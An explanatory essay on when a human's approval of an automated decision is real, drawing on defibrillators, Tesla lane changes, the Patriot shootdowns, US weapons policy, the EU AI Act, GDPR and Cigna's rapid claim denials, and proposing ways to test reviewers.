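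*Retrospective analysis of shock decision and delivery* examined 41 cardiac arrests in which people used the SAM 360P, a fully automatic defibrillator, providing evidence about patients that manikin trials can't. All 26 patients whose rhythm called for a shock received one immediately. The device analysed heart rhythms 236 times, got 233 right and gave one inappropriate shock. The study had no comparison group, and with only 26 patients who needed a shock, the true share of missed shocks could still be as high as 13%.

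A button might help when a patient is regaining consciousness, because a rescuer can see this and decide not to press it. The automatic device relies on movement, which can also come from someone shaking the patient or doing chest compressions. It detected motion and sounded a warning in 16 of these arrests, and in four of those the patient was regaining consciousness.

### Lane changes

In October 2018 Tesla introduced Navigate on Autopilot, which steered the car along motorways and proposed lane changes to overtake slower traffic or reach an exit. The car stayed in its lane unless the driver confirmed the change with the indicator stalk. In April 2019 Tesla let drivers turn off the confirmation requirement. With confirmation off, the car announced each lane change and made it unless the driver cancelled. This moved the feature from level 5 to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The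 driver still had to supervise the car and keep her hands on the wheel.

When Tesla announced the new setting, it said drivers had completed more than nine million suggested lane changes under the old one. That total doesn't include the suggestions drivers refused and, like an approval rate, it doesn't measure how many refusals prevented a collision.

The American magazine Consumer Reports tested the new setting on highways in Connecticut and published its results in May 2019. Its Model 3 cut in front of other cars without leaving enough space, broke state law when overtaking, and seemed not to react to cars coming up fast from behind. Jake Fisher, who ran the magazine's car testing, called the system "incredibly nearsighted". The testers often had to take over.

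A car that is 50 metres behind and travelling 40 km/h faster closes the gap in about four and a half seconds. If the driver ahead has to confirm each lane change, she can glance in the mirror, see the car and leave the stalk alone. Without confirmation, she has to notice the announcement, check the mirror and cancel before her car moves over. If she is looking at a road sign during those seconds, her car stays in its lane only if confirmation is on.

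The road test found that the software often proposed bad lane changes in 2019, which made confirmation valuable. But the testers were professionals looking for faults, so their results don't show how many of those changes ordinary drivers would have caught. The magazine also didn't compare crashes or near misses with the setting on and off. A driver who confirms a hundred good lane changes may start tapping the stalk without looking, just as users of coding agents approve permission prompts without reading them.

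Since then, carmakers have adopted different arrangements. Tesla's later system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), changes lanes without asking, on city streets as well as motorways, and the driver has to intervene to stop it. General Motors' Super Cruise can also move out by itself to pass a slower car. BMW kept a confirming step in the version it introduced in 2023, but made it much quicker. The car suggests a lane change, the driver agrees by looking in the door mirror, and a camera detects her glance. The design is clever because the driver can't approve the change without looking where the danger would be, though she may still fail to take in what she sees.

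Regulators and safety groups have tended to favour confirmation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, funded by American insurers, began rating the safeguards of such systems in 2024. A good rating requires the driver to start or confirm every lane change. The United Nations regulation on driver assistance that many countries outside the US apply also at first allowed only manoeuvres that the driver starts or confirms. A 2025 amendment allowed the car to start lane changes by itself on motorways. These rules are judgements about what is prudent, since neither body had a trial comparing crash rates with and without confirmation.

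### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, described its two modes in 2006 in terms that match the cockpit vocabulary. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve a launch, which is management by consent. In automatic mode, the operator has a limited time to veto one, which is management by exception. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. A person's role was different in each case.

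On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. According to the British military inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the battery queried the aircraft's identification equipment and got no reply, probably because the equipment had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide. They believed a missile was coming towards them and launched in self-defence, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

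The crew made this decision themselves, and the inquiry found that they had followed their rules of engagement. It put much of the blame on software whose criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and on training that had concentrated on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms. The crew also lacked the wider picture of air traffic that other units had, because much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course.

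However, waiting seemed dangerous to the crew, because if the track had been a real missile, doing nothing could have killed them. Requiring their approval could protect the Tornado only if they doubted the machine, and almost all the information they could check came from that same machine.

On 2 April another battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the events in *Army of None* (2018). The system showed an incoming ballistic missile that didn't exist. The launchers were on standby, and the battery couldn't fire until an order came to bring them to "ready". The system was in automatic mode, so it fired at the false target once the launchers were ready, and the missiles hit White's aircraft.

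By this account, people took a step they thought was preparation, but it removed the last barrier to a launch. The students in Aachen made the opposite mistake when they looked for a button on a machine that needed none. In both cases, people were wrong about what the machine would do if they did nothing more.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in a January 2005 report. It described the system's operation as "largely automatic" and said that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That approach suited the heavy missile attacks for which the Army had designed the Patriot, but in Iraq the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken 1 flight in 10,000 for a missile, there would have been about four false alarms and nine real ones, so a crew that believed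 every alarm would have been wrong almost a third of the time. The board recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more involvement and control.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the Patriot for decades, led the Army's study of human factors in the shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) he argues that switching a system to manual approval achieves little if the crew can't judge the system's proposals. He writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew becomes "a de facto fully automated system". Army training had concentrated on routine drills, and crews had learned to act quickly on the system's classifications. Hawley wanted longer and more demanding training that included situations in which the machine was wrong.

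The Tornado case supports Hawley's view, because the crew had a decision to make and still accepted the software's classification. The F/A-18 case is weaker evidence for it. Better training might have led somebody to question the missile track, but a mode that required separate approval to fire would have delayed the launch until someone approved it, even if everyone had believed the track.

### What the American rules require

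The Pentagon's main policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) matches its three classes to the "loop" phrases:

| Class | The person's part | If nobody does anything more |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous (in the loop) | Selects the individual targets or specific groups of targets | The weapon attacks no new target |
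| Operator-supervised autonomous (on the loop) | Can monitor the weapon and halt an attack | The attack goes ahead |
| Autonomous (out of the loop) | Activates the weapon | The weapon can select and attack targets |

Semi-autonomous weapons include "fire and forget" missiles, which guide themselves to a target that a person has chosen. An operator may also select a group of targets, so one decision can cover several vehicles. As with an agent's plan, a person's control depends on how much each approval covers.

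None of the three classes is forbidden. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that, contrary to some news reports, American policy doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons of every class to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can meet this standard by studying an area, deciding that an autonomous weapon is suitable and sending it there, after which it may attack without anyone confirming the target.

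"Appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The US government explained in a 2018 paper that the right level of judgement can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. This is reasonable, because a gun that shoots at incoming missiles and a drone that hunts for people shouldn't need the same controls. But the phrase alone doesn't guarantee an operator a minimum amount of time or information, or the right to be asked.

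The directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the military can field it. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review. Neither do certain supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for an operator to handle, as long as they target objects and not people. In effect, the directive allows these weapons to fire by default where waiting for consent would defeat their purpose.

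The Navy's Phalanx gun is one such defence. In automatic mode it searches for, tracks and fires at incoming missiles with no human input, according to *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?* (Saxton, 2026), by a writer with a background in defence technology. A missile skimming the sea allows two or three seconds to react. Saxton counts Israel's Iron Dome among the systems that fire without approval for each shot, whereas Human Rights Watch described an operator who has to give the command to fire. Both descriptions could be accurate, since such a system may have more than one mode.

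Saxton contrasts Phalanx with software from the company Occam, which lets Ukrainian drones wait inside a set area and strike whatever advances through it. Occam's founder compares the software to a sophisticated minefield. A person decides beforehand where the drones wait and how they should behave, and is not involved after that. Phalanx also acts without approval, but it targets missiles and shells, and a sailor can switch it off as soon as the threat has passed.

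Two other requirements in the directive are directly relevant to the Patriot cases. The controls must make clear to trained operators which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform itself. This addresses the kind of confusion that preceded the launch at White's aircraft. And if a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator, so that it doesn't continue on its own when circumstances no longer match the original decision.

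### Twenty seconds for a target

The directive applies only to weapons, so software that only recommends targets may fall outside it, even if a strike follows within minutes. Israel has its own rules, but allegations about its war in Gaza show why this matters.

In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said that early in the war a person often spent about 20 seconds on a marked target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. One officer said he had contributed nothing as a human except "a stamp of approval". The officers also said the army knew from a sample that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases.

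The Israeli army denied this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that the software was a database for cross-checking intelligence. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law and the army's own rules.

Outsiders can't settle this disagreement from the published statements. Several officers gave similar accounts, which makes it less likely that one of them invented the story, but they were anonymous and their experience may not represent the whole army. It is also possible that the army's rules required an independent examination and some units didn't carry it out.

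If the officers are right, the check could catch hardly any of the errors that mattered. Suppose 10 of every 100 marked people were not militants, and one of those 10 was a woman. Confirming that the target was a man would save her but none of the nine men. Spending longer on the same check wouldn't help the men, because an officer would have to look at different evidence, such as why the software had marked this person and whether he was still using the phone that led the software to him.

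Twenty seconds is little time even for a much easier decision. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw only a short description of an office task took a median of 16 seconds to judge it, and approved 55% of the unsafe requests. But the officers hurried for a different reason than a sailor facing a missile. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each of 60 targets would finish in 20 minutes, so the pace came from the demand for targets and from what superiors accepted as a check, both of which a commander could have changed.

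NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says that in the first days of the war with Iran in 2026, the US mistakenly struck a girls' school that its records labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. It also says that Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. This doesn't establish that AI selected the school, but it does show a limit of human approval. If a target is proposed from an outdated record, a person who checks it only against that record won't find the error.

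### The policy debate in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes the Pentagon's plans as of early December without mentioning a new version of the directive, so the 2023 rules may still be in force. The Pentagon aims to have its new command for drones and other autonomous weapons in initial operation by October 2027.

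Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, objected to the speed of the revision. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if it cut testing or limited operators' ability to use their judgement. He warned of friendly fire and civilian deaths, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). He also thought an enemy might manipulate weapons fielded too quickly, causing such incidents to turn host countries against American bases.

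Two former officials were less worried about the revision itself. In Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, saw more continuity than change in the memorandum. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, thought 90 days was long enough for modest changes but not for a sweeping rewrite. He called speed without proper testing "a catastrophe waiting to happen".

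Part of the dispute is about words. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. This can't be true if it means that a person confirms each attack, since the directive defines a class of weapons that attack without further intervention. The Congressional Research Service says that the requirement for human judgement doesn't mean that a weapon has a human in the loop. The official may have meant that a person always decides to use the weapon and is responsible for the result. If so, the official was claiming much less than most listeners would assume. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need an update because people don't agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

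Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States, saying that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons. In February the government ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Anthropic sued. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon isn't publicly known to use any company's most advanced models inside autonomous weapons. The dispute was therefore about what the military might do and who should decide.

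Congress may write some of the rules into law. A defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June would require that operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons and intervene or stop them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The weapons would also need a fail-safe return to manual control and a record of how they selected targets. The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Most of its safeguards would ensure that a person can stop a weapon, but would not require the weapon to wait for a person's confirmation before attacking. For nuclear weapons, the bill goes further and would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate.

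The right to stop a weapon is of little use if its operator has no time to exercise it. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress at a September hearing that even human approval might not be enough, because AI shortens the time people have to intervene. CSIS proposes treating the whole process from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. The directive's rules could then also cover the software that recommends targets.

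In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for keeping the decision to kill with people, at least in close combat on the ground. His main example is a mistake he made in Afghanistan in 2009, while leading a platoon of US Army Rangers that had been fighting for twenty hours. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching, so he authorised his men to fire. They fired at the wrong location and wounded two Rangers.

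This is an unusual argument for human judgement, since the judgement failed. Ramos accepts that software might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports. He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the sky or on the open sea, but he would keep a person involved in a city street because it is far more confusing. He argues that a machine which compares images with learned patterns can't infer what a child crouching by the road is doing. Whether software will remain worse than soldiers at reading a street is an empirical question that his experience can't answer. His experience does show that several sources can agree and still be wrong, a problem the Patriot crew also faced.

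### When the wait is worth it

Whether a confirmation step is worthwhile depends mainly on what happens during the wait and whether the person can see something the machine has missed.

| Task | If nobody confirms | Time to decide | What the person can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock from a semi-automatic defibrillator | The patient gets no shock | Seconds, and each one matters | Whether anyone is touching the patient |
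| Lane change with confirmation | The car stays in its lane | Usually as long as the driver likes | The traffic behind |
| Patriot launch at the Tornado | No launch, but a real missile might hit the battery | About a minute | Little except the system's own display |
| Strike on a marked target, as the officers alleged | No strike | About 20 seconds, by habit | Whether the target is a man |

Lane changes are the task best suited to confirmation. The driver can check her mirror for anything the software may have overlooked, and if she delays or wrongly refuses, the car usually just stays behind a lorry for another minute. The main exception is when the car will miss its exit unless she answers, and even then it only has to take a detour.

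Requiring a person to confirm a defibrillator's shock could lead to deaths, but the trials found no sign that it does. Most people pressed the button promptly. They also didn't use it to protect bystanders, so the evidence gives little reason to prefer a model with or without the button. A clear spoken instruction to let go of the patient would probably help more than adding or removing a button. It might also help if the automatic model announced early on that it has no button.

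Requiring confirmation would make the gun useless against a missile that arrives in three seconds, because nobody could respond in time. Before an attack, people can still decide when to turn on the automatic mode, which directions it covers and what it may shoot at, and they have time to consult others. While the automatic mode is on, the gun could still fire at a friendly aircraft, and nobody watching the screen could prevent it.

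The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had longer than that, and a minute might have been enough with better information. Over a working link, other units could have told them that a British aircraft was due on that route. Without the link, another minute would have helped only because the aircraft was about to turn, which the crew had no way of knowing.

For planned strikes on people, waiting is often possible, and the harm from a wrong approval can't be undone. Waiting can also lead to deaths, since a real militant may escape and kill someone later. If each target needs ten minutes of review, an officer with 60 targets a day needs ten hours to check them all. An army that wants those checks has to assign more officers or approve fewer strikes.

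## What the law requires of a human approval

Few laws require a person to confirm each thing an AI system does. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen stressed that officials must be free to disagree with the machine, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. A system can satisfy many such rules without waiting for approval before it acts, as long as a person can overrule it or reconsider the result later. The survey focuses on governments and predates the EU's AI Act, which follows much the same pattern.

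### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its main oversight duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the Act's text as amended in July 2026, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output and notice when it malfunctions. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system safely. The article names automation bias and requires that overseers can remain aware of it.

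None of this requires the system to wait for a person's approval. Suppose hiring software rejects applicants by itself while a manager watches a dashboard and can reverse any rejection. This could meet Article 14, although data-protection law might still restrict it. The rejections continue even if the manager goes on holiday, so she is supervising the software rather than confirming its decisions.

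McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, is partly right to complain that nobody says who the overseer is or exactly how to comply. Another article of the Act requires the organisation using the system to choose people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it sets no minimum time per decision and no share of errors that an overseer must catch.

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires confirmation for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Suppose a football stadium uses cameras to spot banned fans, and the software matches a man at the gate to a photograph of one. The stadium may not turn him away because of that identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

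One of the two people checking a match may be the person operating the system, according to an explanatory recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. If each person catches 60% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 84%. But two people comparing the same blurred photographs will often make the same mistake, so the real gain is probably smaller.

The two-person rule doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum work if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in those settings could lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exemption can remove the check where an error would do the most harm. The Act separately forbids police to make decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of live identification in public places.

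As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. National Law Review reports that an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, and moved that deadline to 2 December 2027. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI built into products such as medical devices. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how to comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Those standards may provide some of what McClune finds missing.

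### When a person's part counts as a decision

Data-protection law restricts decisions that no person really made. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A loan refusal is a typical example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

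A bank could try to exploit the word "solely" by having a clerk click "confirm" on every automated refusal and then arguing that a person had decided. Regulators anticipated this. Green quotes European guidance that oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and a warning from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) that Article 22 still covers a decision that a person has merely "rubberstamped".

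The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of the method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

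The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a person act on the machine's output. If the lender's employee nearly always follows the score, the score may count as the decision, even if the employee formally approves or refuses the loan. The court reasoned that the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so if only the lender had duties under Article 22, the woman would have had no way to get a useful explanation. But the judgment doesn't state how heavily a lender must rely on a score before Article 22 applies.

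Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The law firm DAC Beachcroft points out that anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on automated profiling. The rules took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*).

The same Act also softened the consequences of failing the test. In a passage quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, the ICO describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". An organisation may now take many more significant decisions without a person if it tells people about them and lets them object, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. For most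 other decisions, a person's meaningful involvement now affects only whether the organisation owes people those safeguards, not whether it may use the system.

Organisations often misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those with automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. This can happen when software ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter carefully reads the top 20, because nobody has decided about the other 480. In a draft assessment of its new guidance, ICO (2026) also found evidence that organisations apply "meaningful human involvement" inconsistently.

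### Decisions reserved for a doctor

Some laws require a particular kind of person to decide. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use "an artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" to judge whether care is medically necessary. The tool may not deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

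By the do-nothing test, this law requires a person for every denial, because software can't issue one alone. Unlike Article 14, the law also specifies what the person has to look at. It built on an older section of the state's health code that already allowed only a competent licensed professional to "deny or modify" a request for care as medically unnecessary. That section's wording doesn't similarly limit approvals. Treating denials more strictly makes sense because a mistaken one can leave a patient without treatment, while a mistaken approval costs the insurer money.

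A rule that requires a professional's approval achieves little if the professional signs without looking. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The company's PxDx system checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was one that Cigna accepted for the treatment. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor, who could reject it without opening the patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said it took only 10 seconds to reject 50 claims at a time.

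Checking 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. At five minutes each, it would take 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had paid many small claims. When the company considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. A proper review could have cost more than that. The quick signature therefore made these denials profitable by avoiding the review costs that had protected patients from them.

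One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician. Cigna refused to cover his $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency, which had confirmed the deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test.

Cigna called the coverage a gross mischaracterisation and described PxDx as simple sorting technology that matches codes without algorithms or AI. The company says it uses the process for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, only after patients have received them, and pays 94% of the claims automatically. A provider can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code, and most patients owe nothing extra. Cigna also says its medical directors do review the claims whose codes don't match.

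Much of this may be true without answering the main complaint. If PxDx only compares codes, a doctor has little to add to the comparison, and a missing code is a clerical problem that a clerk could handle. But Cigna told patients that a treatment was not medically necessary, over a doctor's signature. Whether PxDx counts as an algorithm also matters less than it might seem, since SB 1120 covers any "other software tool". (That law was not yet in force when the doctors signed these denials.)

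### What the courts have done so far

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide questions of medical necessity, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used its algorithm. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He found that the plan's plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also addressed California's older physician rule, writing that, based on the allegations, a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request can't even provide oversight.

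The judge dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits. He also found that PxDx had not handled three of the patients' claims, which removed those patients from the rest of the case. The others could still sue Cigna for breach of its duties to plan members and for unfair competition under California law. Courthouse News notes that a ruling at this stage doesn't decide the merits. The judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, including the 1.2-second figure. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm.

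Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed to argue between October 2026 and March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action, and the trial was then scheduled for November 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut. The filing contains no finding on whether Cigna's doctors reviewed the claims they denied.

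### Why a required approval can make things worse

Green would not expect a stricter rule about signatures to solve this. He starts from evidence that people are bad at the job these rules give them. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. When American judges depart from the scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, they often do so to detain people whose scores favored release. Explaining how an algorithm works has tended to increase people's trust in it, even when it is wrong. The low catch rates among people who approve coding agents' commands are consistent with this evidence.

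It is also odd to rely on government staff to spot an algorithm's bad predictions, because governments usually adopt an algorithm when they expect it to predict better than those same staff can.

Green's more serious charge follows from this. He argues that oversight rules legitimise systems nobody should use. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, at sentencing. The court knew of doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because the court has no reason to allow the score if it may not change any sentence, and the score's errors matter if it does. If the court had not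 been able to rely on judges' discretion, it would have had to decide whether COMPAS was accurate and fair enough to use.

The same promise affects who takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person nearest to an automated system a "moral crumple zone". The operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues, for example, that after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, attention settled more on the operators' mistakes than on the machinery that had helped to cause them.

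Green describes a case from Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match. The companies behind the software blamed the investigators, and the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation" rather than facial recognition. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the chief had let his officers use the system, which he himself admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

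An operator can be at fault and still take too much of the blame. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at her phone. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had declined to charge Uber, although federal investigators criticised the company's safety procedures and supervision of its drivers.

Green proposes moving the scrutiny to before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency should have to justify its choice in writing and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public should then be able to review and reject the plan.

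### What a real decision-maker adds

Green's evidence is strongest for predictions. A judge can't check whether a defendant will reoffend, so if she doubts the score, she can only substitute her own guess. People are likely to do better when the proposal contains an error they can check. A doctor who reads van Terheyden's file can see why his physician ordered the test, and a finance manager can see that an agent is about to email the wrong company. Green also cites one encouraging case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes.

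An employer can also make the approver's job more manageable. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance on automated decisions in the UK's public sector, says that human review should be "timely, meaningful, and competent". At Cigna, that would have meant doctors opening the file, having minutes instead of seconds, and being free to pay the claim. Green accepts that better methods could help somewhat, and mentions a promising one in which the person makes a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. But he doubts that training or design can remove the problem entirely. Cost is another obstacle, since an insurer that needs 75 doctors for a job has less reason to automate it.

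A second reply is that when a named person must decide, the affected person has someone to question and a decision to challenge, whether or not the review catches errors. Van Terheyden grew suspicious because a letter signed by a doctor was vaguely worded. He kept appealing, and seven months after his test an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test necessary, so Cigna paid for it.

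His case only partly supports the reply. The doctor who signed the letter gave him no explanation he could use, and the second Cigna doctor didn't help either. An independent reviewer with access to the file and the power to reverse the decision did help. Few patients get that far, and Cigna estimated that only 5% would appeal a PxDx denial. A right to challenge decisions therefore leaves most mistakes uncorrected unless somebody also checks the decisions that nobody contests.

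The lawsuit is a better answer to Elish's worry because the patients are suing Cigna, not the doctors who clicked. They can sue it because the plan and the state's health code both required a doctor's decision, which gave the court a standard to apply to Cigna's whole process. So a rule that reserves a decision for a person can expose the organisation to blame, if courts ask whether it gave that person a real chance to decide.

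### How to tell whether an approval was real

A signature proves only that somebody signed. A regulator, a court or the organisation itself can look for better evidence.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each case | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the file | A file can stay open while the approver does something else |
| Share of proposals the approver rejects | Agreement so constant that she may not be deciding | Good software deserves a high approval rate |
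| Log of the records she opened | Decisions made without the relevant facts | Opening a record doesn't prove she understood it |
| Targets and performance reviews | Pressure to approve quickly | Formal targets may differ from what managers say in private |
| Planted errors | The share of known mistakes she stops | The planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones |

Review time is most useful for identifying approvals that can't have involved a real review. Nobody can weigh a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, but a doctor who spends ten minutes may still weigh it badly. An average can also hide large differences between cases. A doctor who spends two minutes on one claim in 200 and half a second on each of the others averages about 1.1 seconds. Investigators should therefore ask how long each case took, how many cases were approved with a single click, and how the employer uses such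 figures. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, which gave them little reason to slow down.

Rejection rates are harder to interpret. European and British regulators have suggested that if people almost always agree with an algorithm, its decisions should count as solely automated. Green objects that this encourages people to override the algorithm more often, and that their overrides tend to make decisions worse. If the software is wrong in 1 case in 100, an approver who has to reject 5% of its proposals will reject at least four good ones for every bad one.

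A rejection rate becomes informative once there is an independent estimate of how often the software is wrong. An insurer could pick 1,000 proposed denials at random and have other doctors decide them from the full file, without seeing the software's proposals. Suppose they would pay 40 of those claims, while the regular doctors, working as usual, had paid only two. The regular doctors then caught at most two of the 40 errors, or 5%. This method uses the software's real mistakes, but it is expensive and assumes that the second group of doctors is right.

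Planting errors is a cheaper way to test reviewers. Airport security services routinely project images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags and count how many the screeners report. An insurer could slip valid claims into the queue of proposed denials. If a doctor stops 30 of 50 such denials, her catch rate is probably between about 46% and 72%. If she stops none, it is probably below 6%, and it would be hard to call her signature a decision. The insurer also has to count how many correct denials she reverses, because otherwise a doctor who reversed every denial would get a perfect score.

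The software must withdraw each planted denial before a patient receives a letter. Planted denials should be rare, because people who expect errors look harder for them. They should also contain the kinds of mistakes the software makes, because a doctor who stops a denial that lists a date of birth in the future might still sign one for a man whose blood test was the only way to diagnose him.
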